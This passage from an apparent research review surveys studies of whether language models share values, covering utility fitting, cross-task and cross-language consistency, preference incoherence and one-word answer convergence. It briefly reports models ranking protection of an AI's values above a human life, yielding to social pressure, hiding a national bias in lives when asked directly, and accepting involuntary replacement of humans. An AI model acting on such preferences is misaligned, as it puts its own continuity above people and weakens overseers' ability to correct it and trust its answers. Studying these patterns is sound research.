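They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the outcome. In the version they used, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because a model doesn't always make the same choice. The probability of choosing x over y is

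P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has 0.3, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions are as close as possible to the model's actual choices.

This only works well if the choices are consistent. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. No set of utilities can reproduce that, and the best fit gives all three the same average utility and predicts 50% for each pair. How well the utilities fit therefore measures how coherent the choices are.

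The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the approach to people, companies and countries. It uses the closely related Bradley–Terry model and converts the results to Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that the language model will choose the higher-rated option, and a 100-point lead means it is expected to choose that option 64% of the time.

### More capable models, more similar utilities

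Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, all of which are now old. For each pair of models, they compared the two lists of utilities, u and v, by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

This similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. If each list averages zero, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, across different kinds of model. The researchers call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes it, which a later section examines.

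Some of the convergence could come from less noise rather than more similar values. Weaker models were less decisive, and their choices changed more when the researchers presented the same pair differently. Suppose two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9. If each model's measured utilities would correlate at 0.5 with those from a repeat of the whole test, the observed correlation between the models would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Raising the repeat correlation to 0.95 would raise the observed correlation to 0.86, even though the models' values would be no more similar.

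Mazeika and colleagues also elicited utilities for 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. Informed people disagree about many of these proposals, so agreement between models is more informative here than on comparisons with an obvious answer. Most models clustered together on a map that also included more than 30 politicians and party averages. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' answers. If it exaggerated the differences between politicians, the models would look more alike than they are.

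### When the task changes

People usually ask a model to write something, and rarely ask which state of the world it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the writing task changes how a model ranks such states. They had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of Llama) make the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog.

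For 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and animals saved, a model's rankings for two different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. That sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it can hide a lot. Suppose the 50 outcomes fall into five bands of ten, and two rankings put the bands in the same order but shuffle the outcomes within each band at random. Their expected correlation is

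(50² − 10²) / (50² − 1) = 0.96

The real rankings were not shuffled this thoroughly. Within a single domain, such as money or animals, correlations between tasks averaged about 0.9 or higher, but some were much lower. Qwen ranked 14 ways to save or extend a human life, which differed partly in the region where the person lived, and its rankings in the two most different tasks correlated at only 0.42. Overall, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the five tasks. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models, so a high correlation over a varied list of outcomes may mean only that the models put the bands in the same order.

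Some of the changes matter morally. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog, and for none in the other tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, including life expectancy and "better vibes". They tested whether pairs of tasks produced different choices and found significant differences in 37% of tests. On the larger Llama model, rewording the question produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of the output produced them in 5%, so ordinary noise can't explain the effect.

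These results are evidence against a model having one fixed ranking. They are weaker evidence against convergence between models, because the models may all change in the same way. All five moved Global South countries up when writing a video blog and Global North countries up when given no task. Similarly, rewording the Reddit quarrels changed many verdicts but barely changed how much the models agreed with each other. However, the models didn't all favour the same countries to begin with. Claude, Qwen and Mistral favoured the Global South on the four subjective traits, whereas an earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had found a preference for the Global North.

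### Choices that contradict each other

Even with the wording fixed, a model's preferences may be inconsistent. If someone prefers a mildly happy person to a saved alligator, they should also prefer a very happy person to the alligator. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The versions for happiness range from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy a person has ever felt. They compared all seven versions of each outcome with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

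When both options came from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When each option on a ladder was compared with a fixed alternative, better options should have won at least as often as worse ones, but on average this held for the whole ladder in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid twice became less likely to choose human happiness over saving an alligator when the amount of happiness increased.

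| Model | Better option chosen within a ladder | Win rate never falls | Win rate has a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

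The test is strict because a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If dips were independent, an 8% chance of one at each of the six steps would be enough to produce the 59.5% average. A model that never changes its choice passes. For example, if it prefers the alligator to every degree of happiness, happiness has a win rate of zero at each step, which never falls. This probably helps Opus 4.6, which had flat win rates and the lowest share of significant trends. But the researchers scored the base model from its probabilities, not its choices, so tiny fluctuations that would not alter a choice could make it fail.

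Still, the results weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. The models were also least consistent about religion and personal freedom, with consistent win rates on roughly 40% of ladders. They were most consistent about saving lives and species, at 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about religion and freedom. If so, a model would be less consistent on contested subjects, both with itself and with other models.

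A forced-choice test of eight major models on professional dilemmas, which collected 366,120 answers, had similar results. The models gave the same answer 92% to 99% of the time when researchers repeated a question unchanged, but their consistency across different versions of a scenario was only 57% to 69%. Four models put universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) first and four put security first, so only 12 of the 28 pairs of models shared a top value. In dilemmas about defence, however, six of the eight chose security at least 95% of the time. The models agreed more broadly on which sources to trust, favouring institutions.

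### Surveys written for people

Surveys can compare models with people as well as with each other. In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has covered about 100 countries since 1981. The usual map of its results has two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (a focus on basic needs) to self-expression. Tunguz (2026) reports in *AI Worldviews* that most models fell in the self-expression half. The Economist's chart shows many of them clustered among the secular, self-expressive values, far from the populations of most countries.

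Within that region the models were well spread out, and they did not group by company or country. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same developer, were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. Grok was among the more traditional models but apart from the rest. These positions fit a shared lean towards the values of rich Western countries, with considerable differences between models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports this lean in Chinese models.

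Positions on the map are only a rough guide to moral agreement. Researchers usually calculate them from ten questions, which include whether abortion is justifiable but also how happy respondents are and whether they have signed a petition. Two models can reach the same position with different answers, and it is unclear what a language model's answer about petitions measures.

Philosophers' answers seem a better comparison, since surveys of philosophers cover the contested questions directly. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they earned their doctorates, and had the models answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another much less than the real ones did. Depending on the model, the variance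 of their answers to a question averaged between 42% and 69% of the variance among the real philosophers.

Shi and Haupt interpret this as artificial consensus, but a model that estimates the split of opinion accurately could produce the same result. If 60% of philosophers hold a view and nothing in the profiles indicates which ones, the best guess for every profile is the majority view, so the simulated philosophers are unanimous. The actual profiles reveal little, since the strongest correlation between a profile feature and a position was 0.29 among the 1,785 philosophers in the full survey. The researchers also set the models to give their most probable answer, which favours unanimity.

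The models exaggerated some of the same stereotypes, which is a better sign of a common outlook. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations the gap averaged 69 points and was significant in all seven models. This is a shared belief about philosophers. It doesn't show that the models share a view of practical reason, because nobody asked them for their own position.

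Language models can reproduce people's average views even when they don't reproduce how much those views vary. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers of science differed from real ones by only 8% to 9% on average in how much they agreed with a set of statements.

### Which rankings are moral?

Many of the choices in these experiments, such as preferring $100 to $1 or giving an opinion about a country's vibes, aren't moral judgments. The AI Values Dashboard has questions that come closer. It asks models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 which of two people they "trust more to do the right thing" and which of two companies they trust more to be a force for good. It also asks whom they care about more and whom they would rather work for.

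Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". A model that favours one person over another doesn't necessarily disagree with other models, so this doesn't show how similar their rankings are. Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because a ranking of companies depends on both moral standards and beliefs about what the companies have done. Two models might both hold that companies shouldn't mislead customers, yet rank a company differently because only one was trained on reports of a scandal there. They might also hold different standards but rank the company the same because both were trained on the same news coverage.

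Choices between lives are plainly moral, but the results are fragile. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it may deny any such preference if someone asks outright. They fitted a curve U = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If the two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

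N(US) / N(Japan) = e^((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a)

The exponential magnifies small differences, so halving the gap between the two values of b would turn ten lives into about three. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Two models could therefore both answer that all lives are equal and still have very different exchange rates. Whether they disagree morally would depend on whether the stated principle or the forced choices better represent their views.

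Shared rankings show agreement on contested morals only if the choices being ranked raise contested moral questions. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) ran a small test with questions about the long-term future that have no settled answers. Models from different families gave surprisingly similar answers. The answers were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even involuntarily, and of people handing decisions to AI if welfare rose enough. The models differed over how large that gain had to be. They differed more sharply over how to enforce a pause in AI development and over human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out. The test cost less than $20 to run and a language model helped word the questions, so the similarity may not hold for other versions of them.

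## What happens when the same models answer both kinds of question?

The figures so far come from different models answering different questions in different formats. Any of these differences could explain why models agree on 97% of school mathematics problems but 71% of disputes posted on Reddit. A direct test would give the same models factual and moral questions with the same answer options, then count how often their answers match. Most of this research appears in preprints, and only one of those provides figures for both kinds of question, though it was designed to measure something else.

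### Nine models and 3,000 questions

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models resist social pressure better on facts than on morals. Half of their 1,000 factual questions come from TruthfulQA and half from the humanities and social science parts of MMLU. Their 2,000 moral questions come from ETHICS, the collection that Machidon and colleagues also used, and are split equally among everyday wrongs, duties, justice and virtue. They rewrote every question as a choice between A and B, with each letter correct half the time. The nine models, all old and some very small, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models, two Qwen models and one from Mistral.

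As a check on their main result, Kim and Flanigan picked out the questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer before any pressure. They don't say how many questions this was, but the number can be calculated from the sample sizes in their tables.

| | Factual | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| At least seven of nine models agreed | 635 (64%) | 1,349 (67%) |
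| Expected from independent models with the same average accuracy | 44% | 18% |
| Average accuracy | 69% | 50% |
| Answers matching the key on the agreed questions | 78% | 51% |

The models agreed slightly more on the moral questions. The gap is four percentage points, with a standard error of about two, which is weak evidence of any difference but clearly rules out a large advantage for facts.

The moral accuracy is suspiciously low, though. GPT-4o matched the answer key on 48.6% of the moral questions, slightly worse than chance. ETHICS isn't hard or divisive enough to explain this, since Machidon and colleagues' human annotators gave matching answers 88% of the time. And models that were guessing wouldn't agree with one another on two-thirds of the questions.

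Perhaps the answer key no longer matched the questions after the rewriting, in which case the 67% is real moral agreement scored against the wrong answers. Or perhaps most of the models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. That would produce both agreement and 50% accuracy, and the 67% would show very little about morals. Counts of how often each model chose A would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include them.

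### Giving way to pressure

Kim and Flanigan then placed a note above each question claiming that experts, or most respondents, had chosen a particular option. When a strongly worded note contradicted a correct first answer, the models switched 32% of the time on factual questions and 37% on moral ones. When it contradicted a wrong first answer, they switched 40% of the time on factual questions and 37% on moral ones. For each model, Kim and Flanigan divided the switching rate after wrong answers by the rate after correct ones. These ratios averaged 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals. They conclude that models can partly distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones.

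This conclusion doesn't follow for moral questions. In both situations the note contradicts the model's first answer, and the only difference is whether that answer matches the key. If the key matches half of the answers more or less at random, the "correct" and "wrong" groups will be similar, and the two switching rates will be about equal. An accuracy of 50% would therefore produce a ratio near 1 anyway, whether the fault lies with the models or with the key.

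The models abandoned their first answer, whether or not it was correct, about 34% of the time on factual questions and 37% on moral ones. Some individual models showed a much larger gap between the two. GPT-4o-mini gave up 33% of its correct factual answers and 68% of its correct moral ones, while the smallest Llama gave up 68% and 12%, respectively. Kim and Flanigan write that all nine models yielded more on moral questions, but in their table only seven did. Reasoning briefly before answering made the models yield more in both domains.

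Yielding to pressure is also different from disagreeing with other models, because a model that changes its answer can move closer to the others or further away. Suppose two models agree on a moral question and are then shown a note that contradicts them. If they switch independently, at the rates for GPT-4o (13%) and GPT-4o-mini (68%), they will still agree 37% of the time. If both always switch, they will agree every time, so very suggestible models can still be unanimous if they are all pushed in the same direction.

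### Facts, opinions and judges

A study of common sense comes close to a second direct test. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 short statements, and had 2,046 people each rate 50 of them. Other raters had labelled every statement as a fact ("The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church") or an opinion ("Never go on trips with anyone you do not love"), and as descriptive or normative.

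The published results by type of statement compare models with people, not with each other. Almost all the models scored higher on facts than on opinions, using a measure that combines sharing the majority's view with predicting it. Because the answers were yes or no, two models that each shared the majority's view on 90% of statements would have to match each other on at least 80%. If each shared it on 75%, the minimum would be 50%. So the models probably agreed with each other more on facts too.

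However, the raters' instructions defined an opinion as something "that might be held true by some but not by others", which is close to the definition of a contested question. Facts also scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale of how widely people shared and recognised a view. The comparison therefore can't separate a question's subject from how settled it is. The descriptive and normative labels would separate the two better, since "Treat others how you want them to treat you" is normative but hardly contested. Nguyen and colleagues have published their data, so someone could calculate how often the models match on each kind.

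*JudgeProfile* (2026) found more agreement about harmfulness than about factual accuracy, but this may not mean that models agree more on moral judgments. In the study, 21 models each chose the better of two replies and rated them on particular qualities. When models chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness but only 64.2% about factual accuracy. Two features of the comparison could produce this gap. If most replies were harmless, models would agree on harmfulness without having to make difficult decisions. Also, looking only at cases where models chose different winners tends to select cases where they disagreed about whatever usually decides the winner, which often includes accuracy.

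Other studies have compared kinds of question, but they measured how consistently each model answers rather than how often models agree. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on exam questions and questions about values, varying the wording, framing and format. Whether a model kept its answer depended on the combination of model, dataset and kind of change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were highly consistent on a mathematics task, but when asked five times which emoji went with a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers on more than half of the tweets. Inconsistency limits how often two models can match, but choosing an emoji isn't a moral judgment.

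*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives four examples of scoring factual answers and four of scoring advice. Model judges and people converged on the factual answers. When scoring advice, the models gave too little weight to factors such as whether the person could afford what the answer recommended. Models can therefore agree with each other while differing from people in the same way, but so few examples can't establish how often this happens.

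### Agreement by subject on MMLU

MMLU's 57 subjects share a four-option format, which should make them easy to compare, but its two moral subjects would not show how much models agree on contested morals. Questions in "moral scenarios" describe two acts and ask which of them, if either, is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Questions in "moral disputes" mostly ask what philosophers have argued about controversial issues, so they are largely factual. Both subjects have answer keys, as do abstract algebra and history.

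Nobody appears to have published how much models agree on each MMLU subject. Kim and colleagues combined the subjects in their 2025 leaderboard study, but their code and data are public, so measuring agreement by subject would be a small project.

The nearest published result is from Goel and colleagues, who measured how similar models are beyond what their accuracy explains. They plotted this measure, called CAPA, for each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different families within each group. In all 14 subjects, the more accurate models were more alike. The plots have no printed values, and none of the subjects is devoted to morals.

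The same researchers ran another experiment that included moral questions. They converted 15 datasets, including science questions and the part of ETHICS about welfare, to a two-option format and compared 12 pairs of small open models. Similarity depended mostly on the dataset and varied little from pair to pair. This suggests that a question's subject, or how a dataset presents it, can matter more than which two models answer it. But the researchers had trained some of the models on each dataset's answers, and they again plotted the results without giving a number for each dataset.

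*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) has results by subject for 4,272 models, but they measure accuracy rather than agreement. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916, so models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others. Mathematics was hard for these models, and fewer than half of them answered most of the questions in high-school mathematics and abstract algebra correctly.

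Since low accuracy limits agreement, many of these models probably agree less on MMLU's mathematics than on its easier factual subjects. The best models of 2026 get nearly all school mathematics right, so they wouldn't show this pattern.

### One-word answers

When every reasonable answer to a question is correct, accuracy can't explain why models agree. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models from more than twenty developers on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times.

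| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% |
| A tree | oak | 95% |
| A tool | hammer | 95% |
| A flower | rose | 92% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| A gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| A virtue | honesty | 23% |

The most common answer took 58% in the median category and at least 80% in 28 of the 96 categories. If the most common answer has a share p, two answers drawn at random match between p² and p of the time. They therefore match at least 90% of the time for trees, about as often as leading models match on short moral questions, and at most 23% of the time for virtues.

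The models didn't simply choose common words. The top answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 categories. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the actual 63%. Without the instruction to use one word, 95% still answered oak for trees, although the top painter changed from Picasso to van Gogh. The 87 models from the larger developers agreed slightly more than the whole group, so small models weren't responsible for the agreement.

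Parikh also scored each model by how unusual its answers were. The score for one answer is

s = −log₂[(n + 1)/(N + V)]

where n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers. An answer that half the others give scores about 1 bit, and one that nobody else gives scores nearly 10. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, averaging 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, at 5.30. Reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that allowed Parikh to turn it off. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some of the latest Claude models became less so.

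Models that avoided the most common answer still didn't vary much. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked for an unusual fruit, they chose durian 44% of the time. Models from the same family shared more of their rare answers than Parikh's baseline predicted, but the test couldn't identify any pair as unusually alike.

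People's answers vary more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models with a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004, using the first answer each student gave. Across the 20 categories common to both, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the models' responses in its category and 31% of the students'. Country was an exception, because 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader population would probably vary more.

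Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage, to see when the convergence appears. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the base model gave the answer most common among the other models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on example answers, and to only 57% after the later stages of post-training. Some of the rise to 54% comes from learning to answer questions at all. But the base model already ranked the most common answer first among about six popular answers in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so much of the preference was there before post-training.

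The virtue prompt doesn't show that models agree less on morals than on trees, because naming a virtue isn't a moral judgment. A model that answers "honesty" hasn't denied that courage is a virtue or ranked honesty above it, so two models could give different answers and still agree on every moral question. Answers to the reptile prompt were nearly as scattered, with 27% for the top answer, but that isn't evidence that models disagree about which animals are reptiles. A moral version of the prompt would ask whether courage is a virtue, or whether a particular lie was wrong.

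### Facts and morals, settled and contested

Models seem to agree more on settled moral questions than on contested ones. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) had 20 models score the acceptability of various acts in different countries. All 20 gave negative scores to wife beating and terrorism, averaging −0.87 and −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. In 70% of the cases where the models conflicted, they split into two camps, often over homosexuality, abortion or divorce in strongly religious countries. But a model scoring divorce in a particular country may be estimating local opinion instead of giving its own verdict.

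The best available figures for agreement between pairs of models are these:

| | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and fact | School mathematics: about 97%. Exam questions: 62% to 84% (kappa about 0.6 to 0.8) | Claims sent to a fact-checker: 49% to 76% (kappa about 0.3 to 0.6) |
| Moral judgment | Short questions from ETHICS: 91% (kappa 0.82) | Reddit quarrels: 63% to 77% (kappa 0.32 to 0.62) |

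The mathematics figure is from Liu, the exam figures are from Yang and Wang, and the ETHICS figures are from Machidon and colleagues. The contested figures are from the 997-claim study and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models. The kappas for exam questions assume that models use each of ten answer letters about equally often.

In both rows, agreement is lower on contested questions. The two rows have similar kappas, as expected if agreement depends more on how settled a question is than on whether it is moral. But each cell has different models and a different format. Some of the models behind the exam figures scored only a little above 60%, so today's best models would match more often. ETHICS offers two answers, the quarrels and claims five, and most of the exam questions ten, and kappa only partly corrects for this difference.

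The division into columns is uncertain too, because nobody surveyed informed people about all these questions. Many of the Reddit posts have one party clearly at fault, and some ETHICS questions divide people. The contested moral cell would also look very different if it used short questions with two answer choices. Madur's five models were unanimous on nine of ten policy dilemmas that people argue about, so pairs of models gave the same answer at least 94% of the time. Across all 100 of Madur's scenarios, Claude and GPT-5.5 had a kappa of about 0.84, slightly higher than the figure for ETHICS.

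## Does the pattern hold across languages?

Almost all the agreement figures so far come from questions in English. With more than one language, there are two quantities to measure. Cross-language consistency is how often one model gives the same answer to the same question in two languages. Cross-model agreement is how often two models give the same answer to the same question in one language.

Agreement between models is separate from each model's consistency across languages. If Claude and GPT both approved of assisted dying in Dutch and condemned it in Polish, they would agree in each language even though both changed their answers. They could also disagree in both languages while each gave the same answer in Dutch and Polish. Most multilingual research measures how one model's answers change between languages. No study appears to have measured cross-model agreement on both facts and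 morals in several languages, so the evidence on whether the English pattern holds elsewhere is indirect.

### Mathematics

A sum has the same answer in Yoruba as in English, so a model whose answer changes with the language is wrong in at least one of them. Multilingual mathematics tests usually report accuracy, which limits both a model's consistency across languages and its agreement with other models. If a model gets 95% of problems right in English and 60% in Yoruba, its answers must differ on at least 35% of them, so its consistency can't exceed 65%. Low accuracy also lowers agreement between models, as it does in English, so two models may seem to disagree about mathematics because they understand Yoruba poorly.

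*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 27 models on 500 math problems in each of 18 underrepresented languages, from Hindi and Polish to Chuvash and Lower Sorbian. Native speakers checked the machine translations. Models did better in languages with more text and data available (a rank correlation of 0.65). Their scores in the 18 languages averaged 2.15 points lower than in four major languages. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic.

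These gaps look small partly because scores were low in every language. The researchers limited answers to about 2,000 tokens, and many models reached that limit before they finished. A model that scores 5% in English can drop by at most 5 points in Amharic. GPT-5.4 was among the most consistent, averaging 16.2% in the major languages and 15.7% in the others.

Some of models' weakness in a language comes from difficulty reasoning in it rather than difficulty understanding the question. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved significantly fewer problems in Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic when they had to reason in those languages instead of English. The drop in Chinese was not significant. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) found that models often solve a problem correctly while reasoning in a language other than the question's. A model may therefore answer a Swahili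 question correctly by reasoning in English, and models that all do this will agree more on Swahili questions than they would if they reasoned in Swahili.

### Facts

A model can know a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, devised a measure of this called RankC, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The model ranks the same M candidate answers in each language, from most to least probable. Then

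RankC = Σ wⱼ × P@j, with wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σₖ e^(M−k)

where P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights wⱼ make the top of the ranking count most. With three candidates they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

If a model asked for Australia's capital ranks Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne in English and Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne in Spanish, the top answers differ but the top two and top three contain the same cities, so RankC is 0.245 + 0.090, or about 0.34. If it gives the same ranking in both languages with Sydney first, RankC is 1, although its top answer is wrong.

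*Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes a study by Qi and colleagues, which found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but no more consistent between them. When researchers edited a new fact into a model, it carried over only to languages that were highly consistent with English, as measured by RankC.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but the problem has persisted. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages and describe models trained mostly on English as often failing to express in other languages what they know. A more accurate model still isn't necessarily more consistent across languages. Of the training methods they compared, practice on example answers raised accuracy most on questions like those in training, but another method improved consistency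 more.

One reason models recall facts inconsistently across languages is that they may not connect two names for the same thing, such as "Tokyo" and "東京". *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they don't make this connection. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also depends on the languages' families and scripts.

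*SWORD* (2026) measures both how consistent each model is across languages and how much models agree with each other. It tests whether models accept true statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and reject distorted versions of them. On the true statements, most models' answers depended only weakly on the language group. On the distorted ones, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo showed different patterns of answers in Western and Asian languages. Llama 3.1 also agreed unusually little with other models in every language except English, especially in Korean and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent throughout. Qwen3 seemed consistent across Western languages, but mainly because it tended to answer "false" to everything.

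### Moral dilemmas in translation

An early study gave one model the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning, in multiple languages. The respondent reads a dilemma, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and chooses an action or "can't decide". They then rank the four most important of 12 considerations. A consideration that appeals to principles such as justice or rights earns 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth, for a maximum of 100.

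Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, except that they did not test Llama 2 in Hindi. GPT-4's verdicts changed least across languages. In every language tested, all three models leaned towards hiring a minority candidate in a prejudiced community and towards a rich country sharing its innovations with a poor neighbour. Every model gave different answers in different languages when asked whether students should occupy a building to protest against the Vietnam War.

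ChatGPT's score for principled reasoning fell from 48 in English to 26 in Hindi, no better than choosing considerations at random. The drop looks like a lack of competence in Hindi, and Llama 2 sometimes replied in English to questions in Swahili or Chinese. The Russian results are harder to explain this way, because the models reasoned about as well in Russian as in Chinese, but GPT-4's and Llama 2's Russian verdicts differed most from those in other languages. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the models had absorbed Russian speakers' values, since the World Values Survey places Russia far from English-speaking countries. But the survey also places Russia close to China, and the models' Russian and Chinese verdicts differed significantly. The study used nine dilemmas, which are too few to settle whether this explanation is right.

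A model may judge a quarrel differently in Chinese than in English because it reads the story differently or because it reasons about it differently. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. It tested nine models on 847 Reddit quarrels and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection, each in English and Chinese, and told the models which language to reason in. In one story, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

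On the Reddit quarrels, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of writers a model blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story's language.

That holds for the overall rate of blame, but not for individual verdicts. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. When Li and colleagues counted changed verdicts instead, the reasoning language and the story's language had similar effects. On the Reddit quarrels, changing the reasoning language changed between 0.8 and 1.2 times as many verdicts as changing the story's language, depending on the model. On the Chinese dilemmas, it changed clearly fewer for four of the nine models. Probably, changing the reasoning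 language shifts verdicts in one direction, while changing the story's language shifts as many or more, but in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of blame moved by less than three points under either change, yet as many as 19% of its verdicts changed. For other models the figure ranged from 16% to 37%, about the same as when the question format was changed in English.

Models were mostly more lenient in Chinese, but they gave weight to the same moral considerations, such as harm and loyalty. When these considerations were ranked by how well they predicted a model's verdicts, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between language conditions. The leniency may have causes other than Chinese values that the models picked up. Their reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. The instruction to be "a native Chinese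 speaker" could also have led them to play a part.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked 19 models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They wrote 460 scenarios and put them into 107 languages with Google Translate. For each language they calculated how often a model spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower. They compared these six rates with 40 million human choices from an online experiment, the Moral Machine:

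misalignment = √Σ(human rate − model rate)²

This measure is zero when a model matches people perfectly and at most √6, or about 2.45. It compares a model with people separately in each language, but does not compare models with each other.

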